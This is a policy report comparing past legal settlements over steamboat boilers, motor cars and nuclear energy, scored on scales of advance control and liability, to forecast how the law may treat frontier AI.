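# What past legal settlements over general-purpose technologies predict about frontier AI governance

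## What a legal settlement is and how an old one could predict a new one

In this report, a legal settlement is a stable legal answer, from a court, a statute or a government agency, to who may use a technology and who pays for the harm it causes. Under the settlement for cars, for example, drivers need a licence, and a driver who carelessly hits someone owes that person damages. Lawyers usually use the term more narrowly, for a deal that ends a lawsuit.

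Steam boilers, nuclear energy, recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), home video recorders, encryption and online platforms have had legal settlements too, and these vary widely in strictness. In 1946 the US Congress gave the federal government ownership of all fissionable material. Fifty years later it shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lawmakers and judges are now working out a settlement for artificial intelligence. If the same few facts pushed the earlier settlements towards strictness or leniency, those facts may also help predict how strictly the law will treat AI.

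### The technologies in question

Economists call a technology general-purpose when many sectors use it, it keeps improving and it makes other inventions possible. Electricity is the usual example. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds that AI meets this definition and compares its timeline with those of older technologies, from breakthrough to first usable product to mass standard. For the personal computer those dates are 1971 (the microprocessor), 1977 (the Apple II and its rivals) and 1981 (the IBM PC). For AI they are 2012 (the image-recognition network AlexNet), 2019 (the language model GPT-2) and 2022 (ChatGPT). By this measure, AI in late 2026 is about where the personal computer was in 1985.

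The label "general-purpose technology" fits some of the old cases badly. A video recorder, for example, did one job. It belongs in the comparison because it raised the question of whether a manufacturer is legally responsible for what customers do with its machine.

A dual-use technology has both beneficial or civilian uses and harmful or military ones. Encryption, for example, protects bank transfers and also hides spies' messages. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, classes genetic engineering as not dual-use, based on biotechnology policy in the mid-1970s. But it is dual-use under the wider definition used here, because the same techniques can be used in medicine or to make a microbe more dangerous.

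Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model behind ChatGPT was at the frontier in 2022 and is far behind it now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that "general-purpose" here means only that a model can perform many kinds of task, whatever its effect on the economy. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* likewise defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Legislators want a definition that companies can check. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Because a fixed number becomes outdated, the statute also requires a state department to review the definition every year. Other governments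 use different terms for roughly the same models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a US executive order used "dual-use foundation models" and that the European Union's AI Act refers to general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

### How law reaches a new technology

Courts use existing doctrine to decide the disputes people bring to them, so a judge faced with a new machine looks for the old thing it most resembles. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, gives several reasons for this. Judges, like everyone else, trust familiar categories. Stretching an old rule takes less work than writing a new one, and an analogy lets a court resolve a case without reopening first principles. The choice of analogy can strongly influence the outcome. In copyright suits over image generators, plaintiffs have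 described the model as a collage tool that stores compressed copies of pictures. Their critics compare it to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, and measuring a picture does not infringe copyright.

Legislatures can write new rules that bind everybody and create an agency to enforce them, or they can do nothing. A court has less room to wait, because once a plaintiff sues, it must eventually rule for one side. So when the legislature doesn't act, the old doctrine that courts apply becomes the settlement by default.

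Much of that doctrine concerns private claims for harm. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes, and in many places the victim must prove the defect but not carelessness.

Secondary liability makes a manufacturer or service provider legally responsible for wrongs that users commit with its product or service. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court narrowed this liability for copyright in Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers copied music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement, the form of secondary liability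 at issue, requires intent. A copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

In a federal country, a settlement also depends on whether state or federal law applies. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one such proposal, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Preemption can make a settlement more permissive without any state repealing its laws, if a weak federal rule replaces strict state ones.

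The largest choice is whether to require a licence before any harm happens or impose liability afterwards. A licence imposes cost and delay on careful applicants as well as reckless ones. Liability costs little to people who injure nobody, but the victim has to find the culprit, prove the case and collect the money. After a very large accident, the victim may be unable to collect. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. A company worth less than a billion dollars could not pay for that much damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little for the size of the harm.

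### Two scales

Two scales capture this choice. The first, control in advance, runs from 0 to 4.

| Score | Control in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone may write and sell a spreadsheet program |
| 1 | Disclosure or registration | Large AI developers in California must publish how they manage catastrophic risk |
| 2 | Mandatory standards or inspection | Every child car seat on sale in the US must meet a federal safety standard |
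| 3 | Case-by-case licence | A drug company needs approval for each new medicine |
| 4 | State monopoly or ban | From 1946 the US government owned all fissionable material |

The second, liability after harm, runs from 0 to 3.

| Score | Liability after harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immunity | A US website generally owes nothing for a user's defamatory post |
| 1 | Limited: capped, or only on proof of intent | An internet provider pays for subscribers' illegal copying only if it intended the copying |
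| 2 | Ordinary negligence or product liability | A toaster manufacturer pays if faulty wiring starts a fire |
| 3 | Strict liability or presumed fault | A demolition firm pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it set the explosives |

Low scores on these scales are permissive and high scores are restrictive. The scores are judgements made for this comparison, and someone who knows the law well could fairly move several of them by a step. SB 53 is a borderline case. It scores 1 because large developers write their own safety frameworks and no official has to approve the model, but it sounds like a mandatory standard because they must publish those frameworks and follow them. Product liability scores 2 even where it is formally strict, because the victim must still prove a defect.

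Nuclear power shows why a single scale from permissive to restrictive fails. An American company cannot run a reactor without a federal licence, which scores 3 for control in advance. Yet since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what the company owes the public after an accident, which scores 1 for liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the cap as a way to encourage private investment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the cap has two layers. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the operators of every large power reactor in the country pay an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool comes to more than $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond it under the scheme.

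Nuclear power's two scores add up to 4. A child car seat, which has a mandatory standard and ordinary product liability, scores 2 and 2, so its total is also 4. The total is therefore not enough to show what the law does to either industry.

Even two scales lose some information. A $16 billion liability cap and a requirement to prove intent both score 1, but people injured in a moderate accident can recover in full under the cap, while the intent requirement leaves most people who are harmed with nothing from the provider.

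### The Collingridge dilemma

How much a settlement can achieve depends partly on when it comes. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can steer a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have warned it about air pollution or lead in petrol. Now the damage is easy to list, but the car is very hard to change because so many other technologies depend on it. Vermeer sees the same pattern in the internet. A different design for the domain name system, which translates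 web addresses into the numbers computers use, might have made censorship by authoritarian governments harder, but few people were thinking about that when the system would have been easy to redesign.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects this early in its development, and advised making decisions that are easy to reverse. Croy has a good objection. Keeping a decision reversible costs money, and someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution from cars could not have known how much to spend on watching for it. Reversibility therefore helps only if there is some foresight. Croy argues that foresight comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, yet people could forecast its effects far better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars.

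Later experience supports the milder reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but often manageable. It counts nuclear power, which Collingridge took as the worst case, among the successes. The only large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The article credits layered safety systems and the small number of sites, all run by technically competent operators. It finds control much harder where the risk depends on how people respond to an invention, or where the capability is diffuse and hard to define.

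Frontier AI belongs partly to both groups. Its uses are extremely diffuse, but its production is concentrated because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Vermeer points out that the internet's dangers to human safety were largely unforeseen, while people have warned about AI from its beginnings. Those warnings weaken the first half of the dilemma but don't remove it, because people can foresee a danger without knowing which rule would prevent it.

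If Collingridge is roughly right, the date of a settlement should affect its content. Early rules would be easy to impose but poorly targeted, while later rules would be better informed but would have to accommodate the customers, investors and workers who by then depend on the technology.

### From old settlements to a forecast

The forecasting method starts by scoring the old settlements on both scales. The next step is to list facts that might have raised or lowered each score, such as whether the technology had killed people in public view or depended on a physical material that officials could count. Some of those facts will correlate with the scores, and checking them for AI then gives a predicted score on each scale. Forecasting researchers have a formal version of this method called structured analogies, in which they list similar past cases, rate how similar each is to the present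 one, and derive a forecast from the outcomes.

Past settlements can help predict a new one only if the same factors decided them. If accidents drove the law on steam boilers but export markets drove the law on encryption, there is no common rule to apply to AI. With only seven cases, it is also very easy to find a common rule that isn't there. Suppose four settlements were permissive and three restrictive, and a "factor" is assigned to each case by coin toss. The chance that it matches the split exactly, in one direction or the other, is 2 in 128. With twenty such factors, the chance that at least one matches exactly is about 27 per cent, and the chance that at least one matches with no more than one misfit is above 90 per cent. So besides a good fit, there should be historical evidence that the factor influenced the outcome, such as a legislator citing an explosion when proposing a bill.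 The factor should also hold for a case that wasn't used to choose it.

The other condition is that someone must be able to code the new case before its outcome is known. Vermeer attributes the early success of US controls on encryption to agreement between the government and academics, and their later failure to the loss of that agreement. This may well be right, but agreement is much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Physical control looks more promising as a predictor, but it is also hard to code. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies, describes proposals to govern advanced chips much as governments govern uranium. Researchers in the same literature acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. So physical control seems roughly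 possible for training a frontier model but not for copying one, and a forecaster has to decide how to code the case before seeing what legislatures do.

Hatz defends historical comparison against critics who say AI and nuclear technology are too different. Scholars use the nuclear case to supply concepts, to learn what will not work and to open bold proposals to discussion, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Prediction requires more, because a forecast fails if the technologies differ on a factor that decided the old outcome, even if the comparison is otherwise useful. Hatz also notes the standard warning about relying on a single case, since there is only one nuclear history and nobody can rerun it.

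The people making the law also know the old cases, which complicates prediction. *AI is Like…* describes a 2011 experiment in which readers who saw crime described as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while the word "virus" moved some readers towards public-health measures. Most readers in both groups still preferred law and order. If lawmakers respond to comparisons in the same way, a popular analogy may help bring about the outcome it predicts, though the experiment suggests the effect would be modest.

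### Why these seven

This report covers these seven technologies partly because their legal settlements vary so much, from state ownership to immunity. If every case had ended in licences, we could not use them to learn why some technologies are not licensed. The report also covers them because people already use these cases to reason about AI. Vermeer studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were proposing to borrow from their governance. *AI is Like…* includes the internal combustion engine among its comparisons. The steam boiler and the video recorder are included more for variety.

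Choosing cases this way favors technologies that the law treated memorably, because those become the stock comparisons. It leaves out technologies like the spreadsheet, which spread through offices without a legal settlement of its own. The seven cases are therefore a better guide to the kind of settlement AI will get than to whether it will get one soon. They also come mostly from the United States, where federalism, free-speech law and frequent lawsuits shaped the results.

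## Steamboats and motor cars: safety laws after accidents

Boiler explosions on steamboats led to the first federal safety law in the United States, in 1838. Cars killed far more people, but Congress gave no agency general power to set safety standards for them until 1966. The steamboat law came 22 years after the country's first deadly steamboat accident, and the car law came 67 years after its first deadly car accident.

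### Exploding boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and Ohio had to push against fast currents in shallow water, so their builders chose light engines that ran on high-pressure steam. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes rows of long iron boilers on the main deck, with passengers directly above or beside them. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires going during stops to save time, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine and stopped when it did. As the water boiled away, the fire heated bare iron until it weakened and burst.

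Nobody kept an official count of steamboat deaths. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites the historian Louis Hunter's estimate of 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848. Bernhardt reports that Denault's own recount for roughly the same years came to 2,221, with 79 per cent of them on the western rivers. Counts for single disasters also differ. For the steamboat Moselle, which blew up near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838, *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81 deaths and Langlois and colleagues give 151, while the passenger and survivor numbers in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* imply more than 180.

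Congress responded to the worst explosions, though often without passing a law. After an explosion on the Aetna killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, a House bill proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but it did not pass. After an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, the House asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers exploded. Historians regard this payment as the first federal research grant.

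A team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran the experiments from 1831 to 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the common belief at the time that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. They also found that adding cold water to very hot steam lowered the pressure, contrary to the theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. A boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. The team recommended better water gauges and better iron. The Institute's journal published the report, but only 500 separate copies were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. A second federal report in 1849 reprinted long extracts and ran to 10,000 copies.

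### The 1838 Act

By early 1838 two presidents had asked for a steamboat law and the Senate had passed a bill. Langlois and colleagues credit the explosion of the steamboat Moselle with persuading the House to act. In June a boiler exploded on the Pulaski at sea. Brockmann quotes a contemporary who saw southern members of Congress grieving for friends who had been on board and wrote that "legislation must be had on the subject". On 7 July Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels.

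The Act required hull inspections every year and boiler inspections every six months, and no steamboat could operate without the certificates. A crew member whose negligence caused a death was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years of hard labour. In a civil suit, an explosion was prima facie evidence of negligence, meaning that the owner lost unless he could show that he and his crew had been careful. Victims therefore did not have to prove carelessness, which was very hard to do when the boiler had sunk.

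The law was strict, but neither half of it worked well. The Act set no standard for boilers, so an inspector only had to write down his opinion that a boiler was sound. His only income from the job was the five dollars the boat owner paid him per inspection. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory or fraudulent, and add that even an honest visual check was almost useless without a pressure test. Few victims sued, so the presumption of negligence rarely applied. People at the time were reluctant to go to court, and many owners had no money to pay a judgment.

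By 1843 Congress could see some of this, and it ordered a study of whether to test boilers with water pressure and what legal limit to set on steam pressure.

### The 1852 Act

The Steamboat Act of 30 August 1852 replaced opinion with numerical limits on boiler pressure. Its standard was a new boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, with a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by their strength compared with this one. The stress in a cylinder's wall is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness, so the standard boiler's stress at maximum pressure was 9,240 pounds per square inch. A boiler of the same plate but 48 inches in diameter would be limited to about 96 pounds per square inch, the pressure that produces the same stress.

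Before first use and every year afterwards, the inspectors filled each boiler with cold water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Cold water hardly compresses, so a boiler that failed the test would leak or split rather than explode. The Act also dealt with the danger at the dock by requiring enough feed water whether or not the boat was moving. Anyone who deliberately blocked a safety valve faced a fine and up to 18 months in prison.

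The same law changed who did the inspecting. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors with experience of steam navigation, and each listed district had two local inspectors on government salaries, who lost their jobs if they took any other payment. The local inspectors licensed engineers and pilots individually, for a year at a time, and could revoke a licence for negligence. Western boat owners supported much of this system, partly because the government would now pay the inspectors. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing also helped the owners by having the government bear some of the cost of selecting good engineers.

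The table uses the yearly rates and mileage that Langlois and colleagues publish for the western rivers, converted back into numbers of explosions and deaths. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 0.25 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 0.08 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 0.10 |
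| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 0.03 |

Deaths per mile fell by about 70 per cent after the 1852 Act, but they fell by about the same proportion after the 1838 Act, which supposedly failed, so a simple before-and-after comparison proves little. Boats had already been getting safer as builders and engineers learned from experience. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend in a regression, they found that the 1838 Act had no significant effect and the 1852 Act had a large one. Their projections imply that there would have been about 130 explosions in 1853–60 if the earlier trend had continued, instead of 47. Projected explosions were more than four times the actual number in 1853 and less than twice the actual number by 1860.

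That estimate warrants some caution. Separate steam pumps, which kept feeding water to boilers at the dock, and clearer glass gauges both spread widely just before 1852, and a regression on 36 yearly figures cannot easily separate their effects from the law's. Denault's 1993 dissertation, as Bernhardt summarises it, concluded that nobody could show the inspection service had reduced the accident rate. The 1994 paper, which Denault co-wrote, is more favourable. The data also leave out fires, collisions and sunken trees, and they stop in 1860. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, more than 1,500 people died when the Sultana's boiler blew up on the Mississippi in 1865, which is well over twice the toll of the eight years before the Civil War.

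Enforcement was patchy too. Bernhardt found that river engineers commonly ran their boilers at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch, far above the legal limit. The Treasury pressed boat owners to fit the Evans safety guard, a device with a metal plug that melted when the boiler overheated. Hundreds of boats carried it, but engineers hated it, and inspectors quietly gave up on it by the early 1860s. Soon after the Act, Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* criticized inspectors near New York as lax about lifeboats and life preservers. A later correspondent of the magazine, however, remembered disasters almost every week before the law and recommended the same system for other boilers. On balance, the 1852 Act probably saved lives, mainly through the pressure test, but it is hard to say how many.

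Historians disagree about why Congress acted. John G. Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the standard history of the boiler laws, presents them as progress, made as public outcry and pressure from scientists and engineers gradually overcame the belief that an owner's self-interest was enough to protect the public. Langlois and colleagues object that the unregulated system was improving steadily. Bernhardt thinks that histories like Burke's rely too much on the legislative record and miss the fighting between officials and engineers. White argues that fear of sudden, random death produced the laws, not a change in Americans' views on regulation.

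White's reading fits the later history better. If the steamboat laws had reflected a new belief in federal safety regulation, Congress should have regulated other dangerous industries fairly soon. But it did not require automatic couplers and air brakes on trains until 1893, although coupling and braking cars by hand had killed and maimed railway workers for decades.

### Cars: strict early rules, then a long wait

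Britain restricted self-propelled road vehicles before they had killed many people. The Locomotives Act of 1865, remembered as the red flag law, covered heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. It limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead.

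When light petrol cars arrived in the 1890s, the red flag law applied to them too. Motorists and manufacturers campaigned against it, and in August 1896 Parliament dropped the requirement that someone walk ahead of vehicles under three tons and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour. That same month, a car at the Crystal Palace in London killed Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian killed by a car in Britain. Parliament had loosened the rules just as the harm was beginning. The red flag law is close to what Collingridge's dilemma predicts for early rules, since it was easy to impose but written for a different machine.

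In the United States, the states registered cars and licensed drivers, and the first big change in manufacturers' liability came from a court. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when a wooden wheel collapsed and he was thrown out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. Under the old rule, a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to the party it had a contract with, in this case the dealer, who was unlikely to be hurt in the car. New York courts had made an exception for products such as mislabelled poison.

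In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court widened the exception to cover anything reasonably certain to endanger life if carelessly made. A manufacturer that knows people other than the buyer will use such a product without testing it again owes them care too. In Losee v. Clute (1873), the court had rejected a claim against the manufacturer of a steam boiler that exploded and damaged a neighbour's property. Cardozo confined that case to its facts, partly because the boiler's buyer had tested it himself. Other states gradually adopted the MacPherson rule, and plaintiffs now use the same body of law to sue chatbot makers.

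MacPherson made manufacturers liable for badly made parts but did much less about badly designed cars. In Evans v. General Motors (1966), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer had no duty to design a car that protected people in a collision, because collisions were not the car's intended purpose. Another appeals court rejected that reasoning two years later. Until then, a manufacturer usually owed nothing if a rigid steering column impaled a driver in a crash, as long as the column was properly made.

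Meanwhile, annual road deaths in the United States rose from more than 30,000 by the early 1930s to about 50,000 in 1965 and 1966. The death rate fell, from 0.18 per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s to 0.06 in 1957, in the figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. Safety campaigns, often with money from the car industry, concentrated on careless drivers and better roads. It was easy to believe that drivers were the problem, since most crashes did involve a driver's mistake.

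Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked that view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (November 1965). He argued that even when the driver causes the crash, the car's design affects whether anyone dies, because people are injured in a "second collision" with the steering column, the dashboard or the road. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965. That July, General Motors executives told his subcommittee that the company spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when it earned $1.7 billion. In March 1966 the company's president apologised to the subcommittee because General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. Both chambers then passed safety bills unanimously, and President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September.

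The Act told the federal government to set mandatory safety standards for new cars. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, so no official approves a model before it goes on sale. Manufacturers must also tell owners about safety defects. States may not set a different standard for anything a federal standard covers, and some members of Congress now want this kind of preemption for AI. But under the Act, manufacturers can still be sued even if their cars meet the standards.

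Deaths per vehicle-mile fell by only 8 per cent between 1957 and 1967, but by 39 per cent between 1967 and 1977. The new standards probably caused a good part of the larger fall, though the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, introduced during the 1970s oil crisis, also contributed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers in safer cars took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Most later researchers have found a net saving of lives.

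### Why Congress was quicker with boilers

One explanation is that boiler explosions killed people in groups and in public, and people blamed the machine and its owner, whereas cars killed people one or two at a time, and people blamed the drivers. Hunter similarly wrote that explosions alarmed the public more than other steamboat accidents of equal or greater size because they were so sudden and violent.

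The figures support this to some extent. In 1846–52 steamboat boiler explosions killed about 0.10 people per million person-miles. Cars in the mid-1920s killed 0.18 per million vehicle-miles, but cars often carried more than one person, so the risk per person-mile was perhaps not very different. The comparison is rough, because the car figure includes pedestrians and the steamboat figure counts only explosions. Still, Congress passed a detailed law for steamboats and nothing comparable for cars. The scope of the 1852 Act also supports the argument. The Act covered passenger boats, while boats without passengers, where an explosion killed only crew, stayed under the weak 1838 system for years. Ferries don't fit this pattern, because they carried crowds and the 1852 Act exempted them.

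As with car crashes, many people in the 1830s and 1840s blamed steamboat explosions on the operators more than on the machines. They thought the engineers were drunk or ignorant, which is why the 1852 Act licensed engineers. The two cases differed in the relationship between the culprit and the victim. Steamboat passengers had no control over the boiler and died because of someone the owner had hired. A careless driver was often the victim, and when he wasn't, he was an ordinary motorist much like the voters Congress would have to regulate.

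Accidents that killed many people at once did not always lead to safety laws either. The bills that followed the Aetna and Helen McGregor disasters failed. Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* compares two countries that faced the same danger from steam boilers in the nineteenth century. France set safety standards, while Britain left the matter to its industrialists. The Moselle disaster prompted legislation in 1838, but the 1966 Act followed no single major crash. A book, a set of hearings and a corporate scandal prompted it, mostly by shifting blame from the driver to the manufacturer. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that puts a risk on the legislative agenda, may therefore matter less than whom the public blames.

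Doubts about federal power are a serious rival explanation for the delay in regulating steamboats. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) ranks them as the most serious obstacle Congress faced, above opposition from owners and disagreement about the causes of explosions. They may well account for some of the delay before 1838. In 1841 a federal court in New York ruled in *United States v. Jackson* that the 1838 Act bound even a ferry that never left the state. But this explanation predicts that Congress would regulate cars more readily than steamboats. Congress regulated boilers while its power was in real doubt, yet it took more than twenty years to pass a car safety law after the Supreme Court had accepted very broad federal power over commerce by the early 1940s.

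Industry strength is a better explanation. Small groups of partners owned most steamboats, companies owned hardly any before the 1850s, and eastern and western owners wanted different things. Three companies made most American cars, and they could pay for decades of advice about careful driving. This helps explain why drivers were blamed for so long, so the two explanations overlap. Industry strength does not explain 1966, when the car industry was about as rich as it had ever been and lost without a vote in its favour.

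Knowledge of the cause also mattered, though perhaps more for when the laws passed than for how strict they were. The 1838 Act came two years after the Franklin Institute finished its experiments, and the 1852 Act came three years after the government printed their results widely. Car safety standards followed more than a decade of research on how people are injured in crashes. In each case, researchers could tell lawmakers what to require shortly before the law required it. The evidence from steamboats and cars therefore favours blame as the main factor, while industry strength and technical knowledge affected how long the law took.

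### The scores

The control scores below cover the machine and exclude drivers' licences. The 1852 Act scores 3 because an official had to certify each boat every year, although this could also be classed as inspection, which would score 2. Britain's law went from nearly unusable to workable for cars in 1896, but its score stays at 2 because both versions set mandatory rules.

Liability under the 1852 Act is the hardest item to score. Langlois and colleagues write that Congress dropped the presumption of negligence at the owners' request. But the statute repeals only earlier provisions that conflict with it, and none of its sections mentions the presumption. The U.S. Supreme Court still applied the presumption in 1853, though that case may have concerned an explosion from before the new Act. The 1852 Act also made owners liable, however careful they had been, if a river captain carried on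 after his pilot or engineer warned that it was unsafe. The score stays at 3, but would be 2 if Langlois and colleagues are right about the repeal.

| Technology and date | Control in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| US steamboats before 1838 | 1: federal registration | 2: ordinary negligence |
| US steamboats, 1838 | 2: inspection without standards | 3: presumed fault |
| US passenger steamboats, 1852 | 3: yearly certificate for each boat | 3: presumed fault, disputed |
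| British road locomotives, 1865 | 2: speed limits and a walker | 2: ordinary negligence |
| British cars, 1896 | 2: a higher speed limit | 2: ordinary negligence |
| US cars before 1916 | 1: state registration | 1: manufacturer rarely liable to the driver |
| US cars, 1916 | 1: state registration | 2: ordinary negligence |
| US cars, 1966 | 2: federal standards | 2: product liability |

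## Nuclear energy: state monopoly, then licences and capped liability

In August 1946, a year after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Congress made nuclear energy a government monopoly. The steamboat and car laws had regulated existing industries decades after the first deaths, but in 1946 nobody was selling nuclear power. Congress eased the monopoly in 1954 by letting private firms build reactors under licence. In 1957 it limited what those firms would owe the public after an accident.

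### Government ownership, 1946

The law began as a bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Early versions reflected the wishes of the scientists who had built the bomb and wanted open research, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Late changes added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February 1946, while senators were still working on the bill.

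The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" under government control. Fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, sustains the chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the Army's wartime plants and ran both the military and peaceful programmes. Companies such as General Electric operated some plants as contractors but could not own the material or sell nuclear power.

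The Act also made all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power "Restricted Data" unless the AEC released it, without any official having to classify it first. On the usual reading, even an idea that a physicist worked out at home was Restricted Data from the moment it existed, and lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

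### Licences for private firms, 1954

Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) attributes the 1954 shift away from state monopoly mostly to the Cold War. Forecasts showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union, or even Britain, would develop it first and win prestige and allies. They also wanted to show that the technology behind the bomb could do some good. Private firms also complained that they could not plan a power plant without the technical data that the 1946 Act kept from them.

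The 1954 Act gave firms access to much of that data and let them build, own and operate reactors under AEC licences. The government still owned the fuel and lent it out. Private ownership of fuel became legal only in 1964.

A utility first submitted a safety analysis of the proposed reactor and site, and the AEC issued a construction permit if it found the analysis acceptable. When the plant was complete, the AEC did a second review before allowing the utility to load fuel. Staff judged each application individually because designs varied widely and nobody knew enough to write standards for all of them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, also reviewed each application.

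In practice the AEC was fairly lenient, partly because the Act required it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more advanced type than the others under review, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The expert panel found too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC then granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. It also refused to give the governor of Michigan the panel's report. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's core melted, though without serious harm to the public.

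### Insurance, indemnity and a cap, 1957

Utilities were slow to apply for licences. A nuclear plant cost much more than a coal plant, and one bad accident could bankrupt its owner. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other industry could buy, but would go no higher because they had no accident record from which to set a price. A 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage.

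The companies pressed Congress for a law on indemnity. According to Walker and Wellock, a General Electric manager testified that without one his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said it would finish its Indian Point plant near New York but not load the fuel without indemnity.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry $60 million of private insurance and committed the federal government to pay up to $500 million more if claims exceeded that. Total liability was capped at $560 million for everyone, including the company that had built the reactor. After an accident that did $1 billion of damage, insurers would have paid $60 million and taxpayers $500 million. The victims would have had no legal claim to the other $440 million, though Congress could vote to pay it.

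The AEC had opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Senator Clinton Anderson chose $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The total was 8 per cent of Brookhaven's worst case for property damage.

Anderson was also angry about the Detroit reactor, and he used the bill to tighten licensing. The final law gave the expert panel a statutory role, made its reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them to get the indemnity. The same Act reduced liability and made licensing somewhat stricter.

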